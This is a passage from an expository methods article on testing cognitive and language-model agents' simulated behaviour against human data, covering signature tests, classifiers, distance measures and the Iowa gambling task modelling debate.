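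Feeding the model a participant's real history is the right way to estimate what was going on in that person's head. Wilson and Collins recommend it for quantities such as the value a person placed on an option at a given moment, because these depend on what that person experienced. Palminteri and colleagues did this to look for signals that matched these estimates in their participants' brain scans.

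### When the researcher cannot rebuild the task

Some environments can't be rebuilt from their settings because they contain other people. In a game against another player, the record shows how the opponent responded to the participant, but not how they would have responded to the model.

Replaying the opponent's recorded moves works only if those moves didn't depend on the participant's. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors always copies the participant's last move, and the participant played at random. A model that always plays the move that beats its own last move would win every round after the first against this opponent, but only a third of the rounds against the recorded moves.

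Traffic simulations differ in how they move the cars around the simulated one. Some replay the other cars' recorded movements, some assume that those cars keep the same speed, and some predict each car's path once, at the start of the run. Chen and colleagues object that in all of these the other cars never react to the simulated car. They use a second model to predict the other cars' movements at every step from the current state of the traffic.

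A researcher can do the same with a game by fitting a model to the opponents and letting the two models play each other. Any mismatch with the real games could then come from either model, so the opponent model needs its own check against data. Replacing every participant with a model, as El and colleagues did with their groups of agents, removes the need for an outside environment, but one agent's errors can then spread to the others.

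Logs of website users pose a similar difficulty, because they show which page a user saw after clicking one link but not what would have followed a different click. If the site's rules are known, the researcher can rebuild them. Otherwise, the researcher can fit a model of the site's responses and start many short runs from real points in the log. Short runs give the simulated user less time to reach situations that the log never covered. If short runs aren't possible either, the researcher can still report recorded-history prediction, as long as they don't call it a simulation.

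## Comparing simulated trajectories with real ones

A free-running simulation produces a batch of sessions, and the researcher has to decide whether they resemble the real ones. Comparing them trial by trial doesn't work, because even the same person wouldn't repeat a session exactly. The idealised person in the worked example picks the better option on 90% of trials, so two of their sessions would match on only about 82 trials out of 100. A model that always picked the better option would match one of their sessions on about 90, so trial-by-trial agreement would favour it over a model that reproduced the person's own process.

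Each kind of session should turn up about as often in the simulated batch as in the real one. Researchers can't check this directly, because 100 choices between two options allow more than 10³⁰ different sessions. Instead, they reduce each session to a few numbers and compare the distributions of those numbers in the two batches. This comparison doesn't test any feature of the sessions that the numbers leave out.

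### Behavioural signatures and a rule for rejecting a model

The most direct comparison is to check whether the simulated sessions show the task's behavioural signature. Palminteri and colleagues say that rejecting a model should ideally rest on two results:

1. The signature is not detectable in the simulated data.
2. The simulated and real data differ significantly.

Finding a significant effect in the real data but not in the simulated data is, on its own, weak evidence against the model. Suppose the real effect is 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is significant, and the simulated effect is 1.5, which isn't. If the two standard errors are equal, the difference between the effects is only about 0.4 times its own standard error, so it gives no reason to think that the model and the people differ.

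In the worked example, the person's rate of choosing A drops by 80 percentage points after the swap. The free-running repetition model's rate doesn't drop at all, so it fails whether the test is for the presence of the effect or for a significant difference in its size. The reward-following model's rate drops by 30 points, which is significantly less than 80. The strict rule doesn't reject this model because the effect is present, but elsewhere in the same article Palminteri and colleagues treat a significant difference as enough for rejection, which would rule it out. Readers therefore need to know the size of the simulated effect as well as whether it was present.

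Palminteri and colleagues also argue that rejecting a model is a more lasting result than finding one that succeeds. Later work may find effects that the successful model can't produce, but the rejected model will still have failed to produce this one. They add that the candidates should include at least one model that can produce the effect and one that can't, because an effect that every candidate produces can't distinguish them.

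A signature tests only the features its designers thought to check. For example, the Q-learning model in the second demonstration reproduced the reversal but not the strength of the dependence between neighbouring choices.

### Sequence statistics, and those that match by construction

Statistics that describe the order of choices cover more ground. The table gives four of them for the worked example, away from the swap.

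| Model | Switches after a reward | Switches after no reward | Mean run on the better option | Mean run on the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own process | 12% | 35% | 10 | 1.1 |
| Repetition | 19% | 19% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Reward-following, fitted to a noisier group | 39% | 55% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Win-stay/lose-switch | 26% | 74% | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The person and the repetition model both switch about 18.5 times per session on average. This agreement is not evidence for the model, because the fitting had already matched its repeat rate to the person's, and a simulation will reproduce any statistic matched in this way. The mean run length, just over five trials, also agrees because it follows from the number of switches.

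Splitting the runs by option shows that the model doesn't behave like the person. So does the full distribution of run lengths, even if we don't know which option was better. Half of the person's runs last a single trial, compared with 19% of the model's. Similarly, many of the wrong strategies in the rock-paper-scissors study had nearly the right move frequencies.

Win-stay/lose-switch reverses after the swap, but it switches after unrewarded trials twice as often as the person does, which a researcher who checked only the learning curve would miss. The person switches far more often after no reward than after a reward, even though by design they never react to a single outcome. This happens because unrewarded trials are more common on the worse option, which this person usually leaves at once. A model that reproduces the contrast may therefore do so by a quite different mechanism.

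Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, trained some language models only to predict each human choice. They trained others with an added penalty for each gap between chosen statistics of the model's sessions and the human averages. On the tasks used in training, the penalty cut the average gap from 0.40 to 0.22 standard deviations. On other tasks, the gap was 0.66 with the penalty and 0.62 without it. With the penalty, the models learned to match particular targets but did not become more human-like in general.

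Learning curves have a different weakness in that they average over people. Suppose each participant switches abruptly, after a delay that is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20 trials. The average curve then falls in a straight line over 20 trials, as it would if everyone had changed gradually. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case in which one of three models of how people parse sentences fitted the group data best, but another consistently fitted the individuals better.

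A researcher can test whether a simulator reproduces differences between people by giving each simulated person someone else's profile. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled the user profiles of simulated online shoppers in *ShopMind*. Their own simulator's divergence from the individual users' behaviour rose by about 4 points, from a starting value between 17 and 19. For several fine-tuned rivals, the divergence fell slightly, so the correct profile had not helped them.

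The same study shows why one session statistic isn't enough. On one dataset, a competing method called Customer-R1 had the second-best next-action accuracy of eleven methods, at 28%. When it ran freely, its session lengths were also the second closest to real ones. But it was second worst at matching how often one action followed another, and in the next-action test it never correctly predicted a purchase.

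A mismatch between simulated and real trajectories can also come from how the task is simulated. Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman (2019), in *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood*, simulated a task in which each pump of a balloon earns money but may burst it. They drew the model's parameters from broad starting assumptions. Some simulated participants averaged close to 200 pumps, while the real participant used for comparison never went beyond 10. This happened because the simulation followed the model's likelihood, which covers only the decision to pump or stop. The likelihood omits the chance of a burst because that chance is fixed and known, so it doesn't affect the fitting. Once the simulation included bursts, the numbers became plausible. With a 10% chance of a burst at each pump, only about one balloon in 200 survives 50 pumps.

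### A classifier that separates real sessions from simulated ones

A researcher can compare many statistics at once by giving them to a classifier, a program that learns to tell real sessions from simulated ones. The usual measure of its performance is the AUC, the probability that it rates a random real session as more likely to be real than a random simulated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

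Rmus and colleagues gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier given only performance on those tasks distinguished agents from people with an AUC of 0.55. One given behavioural measures, such as switching after wins and losses or types of memory error, had an AUC of 0.88.

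They also report how often a classifier accepts a model's sessions as human. On three text-based tasks, it accepted 44% of Centaur's sessions and at most 20% of each frontier agent's. The classifier wasn't trained on Centaur's sessions, and one that was might well reject more of them. Interpreting a pass rate also requires knowing how often the classifier accepts real people's sessions, because 44% is a better result if it accepts only 80% of those than if it accepts them all.

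The danger with classifiers is that they may separate the batches for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Real files may contain missing values or rounded timestamps that simulated files lack. Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, a toolkit for testing simulated users of search engines, therefore reports four extra classifiers beside the main one:

- one that sees only which data fields are present
- one that sees only the order of actions
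- one that doesn't see session length
- one trained on randomly shuffled labels

If the first or the last of these reaches an AUC of 0.55, the toolkit drops the main result.

Even a sound classifier test may not show whether a simulator is useful for the researcher's purpose. Zerhoudi also tested whether each simulator ranked ten search systems in the same order as human relevance judgments did. On one dataset, the simulator that was easiest to detect (AUC 0.80) agreed almost perfectly with the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Another, which clicked by position and ignored relevance, was slightly harder to detect (AUC 0.75), but its ranking was no better than chance. Across 48 runs, the correlation between AUC and ranking quality was only 0.09. Comparing how far down the page simulated and real users clicked predicted ranking quality better, with a correlation of −0.43, meaning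 that closer matches went with better rankings. These correlations are rough because the 48 runs came from only four simulators on two datasets.

### Distances between two batches

One way to measure the gap between the batches without training anything is to simulate each participant many times and average the difference from that participant's real session. *Beyond States* (2026), a study of simulated user sessions, runs each session 100 times per model and reports both the raw statistics and their differences from the matching real session. The differences are useful for comparing models with a common baseline, as that study does, but even a perfect model would not bring them to zero. The idealised person lapses on 10 trials in 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Averaged over many runs, a perfect model gives 10 lapses, which is typically 2.4 away from the number in any one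 real session. A model that lapsed exactly 10 times in every session would do equally well on this measure.

The energy distance corrects for this by also measuring how much sessions vary within each batch:

energy distance = 2 · E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

The energy distance between real and simulated sessions is 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|, where X and X′ are two random real sessions, Y and Y′ are two random simulated ones, E is the average over such pairs, and |·| is the distance between the sessions' statistics. Suppose half of the participants never explore and the other half explore on ten trials, while every simulated participant explores on five. The averages are identical, but a real and a simulated session always differ by 5, two real ones differ by 5 on average, and two simulated ones don't differ at all, so the energy distance is 10 − 5 − 0 = 5.

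The energy score applies the same idea to one real session x. It equals E|Y − x| − ½ · E|Y − Y′|, and lower values are better. In this example, the simulator that always explores on five trials scores 5, and a simulator with the right mixture of people scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Without the second term, both would score 5.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the distance with a measure of similarity, k:

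MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 · E k(X, Y)

The measure is zero when real and simulated sessions resemble each other as much as sessions within each batch do. Zerhoudi computes it on 156 numbers per session, which measure how often each action occurs and how often it follows each of the others.

Both measures depend heavily on how the researcher defines distance. An obvious choice is the number of trials on which two sessions differ. The energy distance then reduces to twice the sum, over trials, of the squared gap between the real and simulated choice rates, so it compares only the two learning curves. It is zero between the repetition model and a coin-flipper, because both choose A half the time on every trial, even though the repetition model's streaks average 5.4 choices and the coin-flipper's average 2. If the distance combines statistics on different scales, such as earnings in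 points and a switch rate between 0 and 1, earnings will dominate the result unless the researcher rescales them.

### Predicting several trials ahead

Likelihood can also test free-running behaviour if the model has to predict further ahead. The researcher gives the model the real history up to some trial and computes the probability it assigns to the real choice k trials later, without revealing the choices in between. For most models this means running many short simulations from that point and finding the fraction that end in the real choice. Scoring the next k choices together would add nothing, because by the chain rule their joint probability is the product of the next-choice probabilities, each given the real history before it.

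The worked example, away from the swap, gives these scores in nats:

| Model | 1 trial ahead | 2 trials ahead | 5 trials ahead | 10 trials ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own process | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Repetition | 0.472 | 0.511 | 0.636 | 0.687 |
| Reward-following, fitted to a noisier group | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.493 |
| Win-stay/lose-switch | 0.573 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.503 |

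Of the three wrong models, the repetition model predicts best one trial ahead and worst at every longer distance. The influence of the person's last choice on its predictions fades, and no other information replaces it. Win-stay/lose-switch predicts better after the first step because it no longer receives the latest outcome, which it weights too heavily.

This test is convenient because it needs only real data and short simulations, and it shows how quickly a model's simulated choices diverge from a person's real ones. But it scores each later choice separately, so a model with the right choice rates and the wrong streaks would still score well ten trials ahead.

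### The likelihood of a summary statistic

Some models are too complicated for anyone to write down the probability of each choice. Stocco and colleagues show how to estimate a likelihood by simulation for models built in ACT-R, a general framework for simulating human memory and decisions. The researcher runs the model thousands of times, records a summary statistic from each run, and smooths the results into a curve. The curve's height at a participant's real value of the statistic is the estimated likelihood of that value.

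The example is a guessing task with 64 trials, in which people say whether a hidden number is above or below 5. The experimenters fixed the feedback in advance, so it didn't depend on the guesses and the simulation could validly reuse it. The statistic compared is the stay probability, the share of trials on which a person repeats their last guess. The model recalls an earlier guess, repeats it if it won, and otherwise makes the opposite guess. It has two parameters, one for how fast memories decay and one for how noisy recall is.

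After 5,000 runs with standard settings, the model seemed to describe Participant 1 fairly well, but Participant 2's high stay probability looked very unlikely. Stocco and colleagues then tuned the parameters to Participant 1's overall stay probability and checked the result against two statistics together, the probabilities of staying after a win and after a loss. The joint likelihood was only 0.007. Retuning to both statistics raised it to 0.028, which they still regard as poor. Participant 1 stayed more often after losing than after winning, a pattern that the model can't easily produce and that the overall stay probability doesn't show.

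Trial-by-trial likelihood gave the opposite result. The model's best log-likelihood was −35.6 for Participant 2 and −45.9 for Participant 1. Random guessing scores −44.4 on 64 trials, so the model predicted Participant 1, whom it had seemed to fit, slightly worse than chance.

The method still has advantages. It works for any model that can run, and it allows for the large variation between sessions in a statistic from 64 trials. Its results are likelihoods, so researchers can use them in the usual model comparisons, provided that every model is scored on the same statistics. But it is slow and noisy. At 5,000 runs per setting, a grid of 21 values for each of two parameters takes 2.2 million runs. Stocco and colleagues found that random variation in the estimates could make an automatic search stop at a mediocre setting. Each added statistic also spreads the runs more thinly.

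### Scoring trajectories with a network trained on people

All of these measures need comparable real sessions, which may not exist for an agent acting on its own. For *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao and colleagues tried to fill this gap by training a recurrent neural network for each of 25 tasks to predict people's next choices from recorded histories. They then froze the networks and used them to evaluate three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash), each with five ways of remembering earlier trials.

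An agent plays the task, and the network assigns a probability to each choice, given the agent's own history. The agent's score is the average negative log-likelihood of its choices, so a lower score should mean more human-like behaviour. Adding memory improved the average score of all three models.

A network can judge simulated behaviour only as well as it models human behaviour, so Cao and colleagues also let the networks run freely. For all 14 features they compared across three tasks, the average for held-out people fell inside the network's 95% interval. In the balloon task, people attempted 36.7 pumps per balloon and the network's median was 37.4, while the language models' figures were between 1.5 and 5.3.

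This is a good result, but some of the intervals are very wide. In the Iowa gambling task, where people gradually learn which decks of cards pay off, the participants' share of good choices rose by 20 percentage points. The network's interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 38, so a group of people who learned nothing would also have passed the check. The intervals are for batches the same size as the agents', normally five sessions. Simulating as many sessions as there were held-out participants would have been a harder test.

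The larger problem is in the score itself, and Cao and colleagues expose it themselves. On average,

score = H + D

where H is the entropy of the agent's choices, meaning how unpredictable they are, and D is the divergence of the agent's choice probabilities from the network's, averaged over trials. An agent can therefore improve its score by becoming more like people or just by becoming more predictable. An agent that always takes the network's likeliest choice has an entropy of zero, and it outscored real people in all 20 tasks where the researchers could make the comparison.

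| Policy | Score (nats) | Divergence D (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out people | 0.438 | about 0 |
| The network, sampling its choices | 0.452 | 0 |
| The network, always taking its likeliest choice | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| The best single choice, repeated throughout | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Random choices | 1.151 | 0.302 |
| DeepSeek with its full history | 0.409 | 0.146 |
| Qwen with its full history | 0.555 | 0.136 |

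The worked example has the same flaw. When choices are scored against the person's own process, a policy that always picks the better option scores 0.105, while the person scores 0.325.

The N-back task shows how misleading this score can be. Participants see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Most don't match, so always answering "no match" scores 0.249 (lower is better) without using memory, compared with 0.458 for real people. GPT-5.6 Luna without memory gave that answer on 96% of trials. With its full history, its balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 78%, but its score worsened from 0.365 to 0.472.

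Cao and colleagues address this problem by reporting D separately. Doing so requires the agent's own choice probabilities, which they recovered for DeepSeek and Qwen but not for GPT-5.6 Luna. For three of the four kinds of memory, greater predictability explained 76–95% of the improvement in the score. The changes in D were small, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

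D is better than the raw score but still penalises predictable agents too little. An agent that always takes the most likely choice has a divergence of 0.130, lower than the main estimate for any of the language-model agents. This is because D averages over the agent's choices, so it heavily penalises choices that people would almost never make but only lightly penalises missing variety. The ordinary next-choice score has the opposite bias because it averages over people's choices.

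They also scored every agent on the same histories, which the networks produced. In four tasks, this removed the advantage of repetition. The best single choice scored 1.28, worse than the 0.69 of a network sampling its choices, but always taking the likeliest choice still scored best, at 0.43. Forcing a history on the agents also changed the situation they faced. The agents would have chosen differently on 43–53% of decisions, and the best kind of memory differed between forced and free play in four of eight comparisons.

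The clearest warning came from whole-session features, which became less human-like when agents had memory, even though memory improved the likelihood score. GPT-5.6 Luna with its full history scored better than people in a planning task about choosing doors in a castle, but it repeated its first choice of door on 96% of rounds, whereas the network's sessions did so on about 50%. Over 44 features in nine tasks, agents without memory fell inside the network's interval 53% of the time, and agents with memory 34–47% of the time.

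A network trained only on human histories is also extrapolating when it is used to evaluate an agent that cashes out after two pumps. Cao and colleagues suggest testing these extrapolations directly by asking people to respond to histories that agents have produced.

### Sample size, noise between people and fixing the measures in advance

A simulation should only have to match a group of people as closely as a second group would. If choice rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the averages of two groups of 30 will usually be within about 6 points of each other, so a simulated average within that range of the real one is close enough. A researcher can find this margin for any of the measures above by repeatedly splitting the real participants in half and comparing the halves.

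Testing 10,000 simulated participants against 30 real ones as if every simulated session were new evidence is a mistake. The uncertainty in the simulated average almost disappears, and with a large enough human sample, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Reporting the size of the difference is more useful, alongside the difference between two halves of the real data.

The number of significant effects a model reproduces depends partly on sampling noise. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) simulated as many participants as each original study had and counted an effect as reproduced if it was significant in the reported direction. By this measure, 50 of 67 effects were reproduced. When they redrew samples from the human participants, some of the missed effects reached significance in only 65–85% of the samples, so even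 a perfect model would miss those effects fairly often. Where the original study had predicted no effect, they counted a non-significant result as a success, a test that a model choosing at random would usually pass.

The number of statistics compared also matters. If a researcher tests 20 independent statistics at the 5% level, a perfect model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A researcher who chooses the statistics after seeing the simulations can nearly always find some that match. Cao and colleagues fixed their 44 features beforehand, so the share that matched is evidence about the model. A perfect model should fall inside the 95% intervals on about 42 of them.

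It is best to settle the list before collecting data. Palminteri and colleagues recommend first simulating the competing models across a wide range of parameters, to check that they differ on the effect of interest. If they don't, the researcher can still change the task or the set of models.

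## Gambling-task and game-learning models put to both tests

Between 2002 and 2015, psychologists fitted one family of learning models to a card game called the Iowa gambling task, and several teams tested the models on both next-choice prediction and free-running simulation. The model that did best often differed between the two tests. Much of this disagreement is due to the equation that updates an option's value after each choice.

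### The task and its models

Participants start with $2,000 in play money and usually draw 100 cards in all from four decks. Every card pays a fixed gain, and some also carry a loss. Participants must learn by trial and error which decks are worth choosing.

| Deck | Gain per card | Losing cards in every ten | Total loss over ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
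| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

A player who drew 100 cards only from decks A and B would lose $2,500, and one who drew only from C and D would gain the same amount. Losses are frequent in A and C and rare in B and D.

Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced the task in 1994 to detect poor decision-making in patients with damage to the lower front of the brain, who kept choosing the bad decks. Researchers have since given it to gamblers, drug users and people with schizophrenia. But a poor result doesn't show whether someone ignored losses, forgot earlier cards or chose erratically. Sullivan-Toole et al. (2022) suggest this mixture of processes is one likely reason for the task's poor reliability. Modellers try to separate the processes by giving each its own parameter.

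The Expectancy-Valence model, from 2002, first turns each card into a utility u, which measures how good the outcome felt:

u = (1 − w) · gain − w · loss

Here w is the weight on losses. The model then updates the value E of the chosen deck with the delta rule and leaves the other decks alone:

E(chosen) ← E(chosen) + a · (u − E(chosen))

This is the update from the reversal task, with utility in place of reward. A softmax rule turns the values into choice probabilities, and the rule's sensitivity to the values can rise or fall over the session.

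Prospect Valence Learning, from 2008, uses the net payoff x of each card. The utility is x^γ for a net gain and −λ · |x|^γ for a net loss, where λ is the weight on losses. When γ is 1, utility grows in proportion to the payoff. When γ is near 0, all gains feel alike and so do all losses. The model's sensitivity stays constant, and it updates every deck on every trial with the decay rule:

E(chosen) ← d · E(chosen) + u

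E(others) ← d · E(others)

The retention rate d lies between 0 and 1. A third model, PVL-Delta, keeps the utility and the constant sensitivity of Prospect Valence Learning but replaces the decay rule with the delta rule.

### Why the decay rule predicts next choices well

A disappointing card lowers the value of its deck under the delta rule but can raise it under the decay rule. *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks* (Dai, Kerestes and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a deck has a value of 10, the decay parameter d is 0.9 and the card's utility is 5. The deck's value rises to 0.9 × 10 + 5 = 14, although the card was worth only half the old value. The values of the other decks shrink towards zero.

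Suppose two options always have a utility of 1, and a model has learned this. With the delta rule, both values stay at 1 and the model gives each option a probability of 0.5, whatever the person does. With the decay rule and d = 0.8, five choices of A in a row, starting from equal values, put A ahead of B by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36. At a sensitivity of 1, the model then gives A a probability of 97%. Each option's value is now a count of how often it was chosen, with older choices weighted less, much like the choice kernel of Wilson and Collins. The decay rule predicts well because people tend to repeat choices.

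When the model runs freely, the same property produces streaks that the payoffs don't justify. Its first choice between the two options is random, but the second repeats the first with probability 73%, and each repetition makes another more likely.

Yechiam and Ert (2007), in *Evaluating the reliance on past choices in adaptive learning models*, measured how much of a model's fit comes from this kind of mimicry. They had 48 students choose among three unmarked buttons 100 times in each of several conditions. One button paid a constant amount, and the other two were gambles, one with medium variance and one with high variance. The conditions differed in whether the riskier buttons paid more on average, whether losses were possible, and whether the payoffs included a little noise.

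They fitted both rules to each person's choices and measured the fit as twice the gain in log-likelihood over a baseline with fixed choice frequencies. The decay rule averaged 24.7 and the delta rule 13.4, a difference of about 0.06 nats per trial. They then fitted both rules to an artificial player who made the same choices as the person but received an identical payoff from every button, so the rules could predict this player only from past choices. The table shows averages over the eight conditions, after a penalty for extra parameters.

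| | Decay rule | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the real payoffs | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| Fit with equal payoffs | 18.8 | −2.2 |
| Difference, due to the payoffs | 1.5 | 13.3 |

When the payoffs carried no information, the decay rule kept nearly all of its advantage over fixed frequencies, but the delta rule did worse than fixed frequencies.

Yechiam and Ert also ran the models freely, using the parameters that best predicted a person's next choices in one condition to simulate 1,000 full sessions in another. They then compared the simulated choice rates on each trial with the person's own. The delta rule came closer than the decay rule in 57% of cases, but its median squared error was only slightly lower, at 0.21 against 0.22, and the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. In simulations of the condition that supplied the parameters, neither rule was clearly better. The experiment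 is strong evidence that the decay rule copies past choices, but weaker evidence that this makes its simulations less accurate.

Their final step is more persuasive. They refitted the delta rule while penalising any parameter values that predicted the equal-payoff player better than chance. The penalty can only worsen the ordinary next-choice fit, yet it improved the simulations. In the conditions with losses, the model simulated more people's choices better than a random model did. Their share rose from 59% to 78% in the same condition and from 73% to 84% in the other. In the conditions without losses, the gains were only 3 or 4 percentage points.

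### Short-term and long-term predictions on a second task

In *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (2008), Ahn and colleagues compared eight models, built by combining two utility functions, two learning rules and two ways of setting sensitivity. Participants played the Iowa task and a variant, the Soochow gambling task. In the Soochow task, the bad decks give a small gain on four cards out of five and a large loss on the fifth, while the good decks give a small loss on four and a large gain on the fifth. A player who dislikes frequent losses will therefore choose the bad decks.

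The researchers measured each model's next-choice fit on one task, its next-choice prediction on the other task with the parameters carried over, and its prediction of the whole sequence of choices on that other task. Models with the prospect-style utility transferred well, but the best learning rule depended on whether the prediction was short-term or long-term.

Later papers report different winners from this study. Dai and colleagues write that it favoured the decay rule with constant sensitivity. Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task*, credit PVL-Delta with the best simulation performance. Both can be right if the first claim is about next-choice prediction and the second is about simulating whole sequences, which would match what Ahn and colleagues found.

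In 2005, Yechiam and Busemeyer compared 24 models and concluded that the decay rule was better both at fitting next choices and at predicting whole sequences on another task. They ran the second test on group data. In *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models* (2008), they tested transfer separately for each person. The decay rule still fitted better, but it generalised poorly and gave inconsistent parameters for the same individual. A model can match a group average while mispredicting which people choose which decks, so the 2008 result matters more for describing individuals.

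### Deck preferences the models cannot produce

A fitted model may fail in simulation because its parameter values are poor or because the model is misspecified. To tell which, Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers (2013), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task*, simulated models across their whole range of parameters and recorded which deck preferences appeared. In their second 2013 paper, they tried 60 values of each of PVL-Delta's four parameters, almost 13 million combinations in all, and simulated 100 sessions of 100 trials for each combination.

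To decide which preferences a model ought to produce, they used data from 394 healthy participants. Just over half drew at least 65% of their cards from one pair of decks:

| Preferred decks | Participants | Average share of cards from A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Rare losses (B and D) | 139 | 12%, 37%, 13%, 39% |
| Good (C and D) | 54 | 10%, 14%, 36%, 40% |
| Bad (A and B) | 18 | 25%, 52%, 11%, 12% |

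The most common strong preference was for decks that rarely lose, and the Expectancy-Valence model could not account for it. Over ten cards, decks A and B have the same total gains and the same total losses, as do C and D. The model gives the decks in each pair equal average utility for every value of w, so it predicts no lasting preference for B over A or D over C. Prospect Valence Learning can produce such a preference. With γ near 0 and λ = 1, deck B has an average utility of about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while deck A, where each loss exceeds the gain, averages about 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

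PVL-Delta produced preferences for the good decks and for the decks with rare losses, but not for the bad decks. The payoffs also explain this failure, because the model can prefer both bad decks only if deck A is more attractive than deck D. Even with γ = 1, the setting most favourable to large gains, the average utility of A exceeds that of D only when λ is below about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 5, so the model would have to give losses almost no weight.

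Only 18 of the 394 healthy participants showed that pattern strongly, so the failure matters little in a healthy sample. It matters much more in the clinical studies the task was built for, because a preference for the bad decks is the symptom researchers hope to explain.

Prospect Valence Learning with its original decay rule could not produce both a strong preference for the bad decks and frequent switching, but the people who preferred those decks switched on 43% of the last 50 trials. This failure is to be expected from a rule that strengthens whichever deck was just chosen. However, a hybrid with the delta rule had the same problem, so the decay rule can't be the whole explanation.

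### The dispute over fit and simulation

The two tests favoured different models for the chronic cannabis users studied by Fridberg and colleagues (2010). As Steingroever and colleagues describe it, next-choice fit favoured PVL-Delta for the control group and Expectancy-Valence for the cannabis users. In simulations with each person's best-fitting parameters, PVL-Delta came closer to the observed deck choices in both groups. Although Expectancy-Valence had the better next-choice fit for the cannabis users, it predicted their choices worse than a baseline with no learning.

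In *Absolute performance of reinforcement-learning models for the Iowa Gambling Task*, Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers compared the three models on seven data sets by next-choice fit and simulation. Only PVL-Delta adequately generated the observed choice patterns.

Konstantinidis, Speekenbrink and colleagues replied the same year in a comment called *To simulate or not?* They pointed out that the two methods gave inconsistent results about which model to prefer. They argued that each method has benefits, and that it is risky to judge a model's overall usefulness by either one alone.

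Steingroever and colleagues replied in *ŵ=.2, â=.8, ĉ=.6* (2015). They agreed that choosing a good model requires several methods, but they had aimed to check whether each model described the data well enough for its parameters to be meaningful, not to rank the models. A researcher who skips that check may draw premature conclusions about a patient's psychology.

The two sides were largely answering different questions. Next-choice fit can rank the Expectancy-Valence model against its rivals, and the model may fit best for some groups. But it can't produce the most common strong preference among healthy people, so its ranking doesn't justify interpreting w as a person's attitude to losses.

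Later comparisons still took fit into account. Dai and colleagues gave both gambling tasks to 26 opiate users and 27 controls and fitted 18 models, which combined three utility functions, three learning rules and two choice rules. One of the learning rules mixed delta and decay to prevent a deck's value from overshooting as in their example. But the old decay rule, combined with constant sensitivity and a new utility function that treats gains and losses separately, gave the best next-choice fit on both tasks.

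The winning model also gave each person more consistent parameters across the two tasks than any other model did. This conflicts with the 2008 result of Yechiam and Busemeyer, possibly because of the new utility function. But consistent parameters may not measure reactions to gains and losses. A person who habitually repeats choices may do so in both tasks, and a decay rule would fit this habit each time. Neither fit nor consistency shows how the winning model behaves in free-running simulation.

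### The same argument about repeated games

The decay rule came from research on repeated games, in which two or more people play the same game for many rounds and adjust to the results. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth added forgetting to a reinforcement-learning model in 1998. They judged their models by simulating whole experiments with parameters estimated from other experiments. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho instead estimated the parameters of a rival model, experience-weighted attraction, from the likelihood of each player's next choice.

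Erev and Ernan Haruvy objected to the next-choice approach in 2005. In Yechiam and Ert's summary of the critique, relying on past choices improves a model's prediction of the next round but makes its parameters less useful for predicting behaviour in other tasks. Past choices account for some of the behaviour that the fitted model would otherwise explain by payoffs, and the effect of payoffs is what carries over to a new game. Fitting the same model by next-choice prediction and by simulation can also give significantly different parameter values, so the choice of method affects conclusions about how quickly people learn.

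Supporters of next-choice prediction kept using it but began to check whether the parameters it produced held up for the same person in a different task. The equal-payoff player was another response to the critique. In Yechiam and Ert's data, the part of the fit due to payoffs had a correlation of about 0.25 with better simulations in the other condition, at least when losses were possible, but the part due to past choices showed no reliable relation.

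A related dispute was about why people often fail to choose the option that pays best on average. One explanation is that they rely on a few remembered outcomes. If a gamble loses badly one time in ten, a person who recalls five past outcomes at random will recall no loss 59% of the time. Another is that some people react too strongly to the latest outcome. Studies of overall choice rates had supported the first explanation, while studies of individual decisions had supported the second.

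*On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (2022) re-examined a data set that had been used to support both strong recency and reliance on small samples. The analyses behind these conclusions had used different models as well as different tests. Those using models that update a weighted average, such as the delta rule, tended to find strong recency, while those using models that sample past experiences tended to find reliance on small samples. The sampling models better predicted both overall choice rates and individual decisions. The apparent conflict between the two kinds of data arose mostly because each camp had tried different models.

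### Two studies in which the tests agreed

Yoo, Keglovits and Collins (2023), in *Lowered inter-stimulus discriminability hurts incremental contributions to learning*, asked why people learn more slowly when the items they are learning about look or sound alike. In their first experiment, 59 online participants learned which of three keys went with each image, in sets of three or six. Accuracy was 78% when the images showed different things, such as broccoli and celery, 74% when they were printed words, and 66% when they were different images of one thing, such as broccoli.

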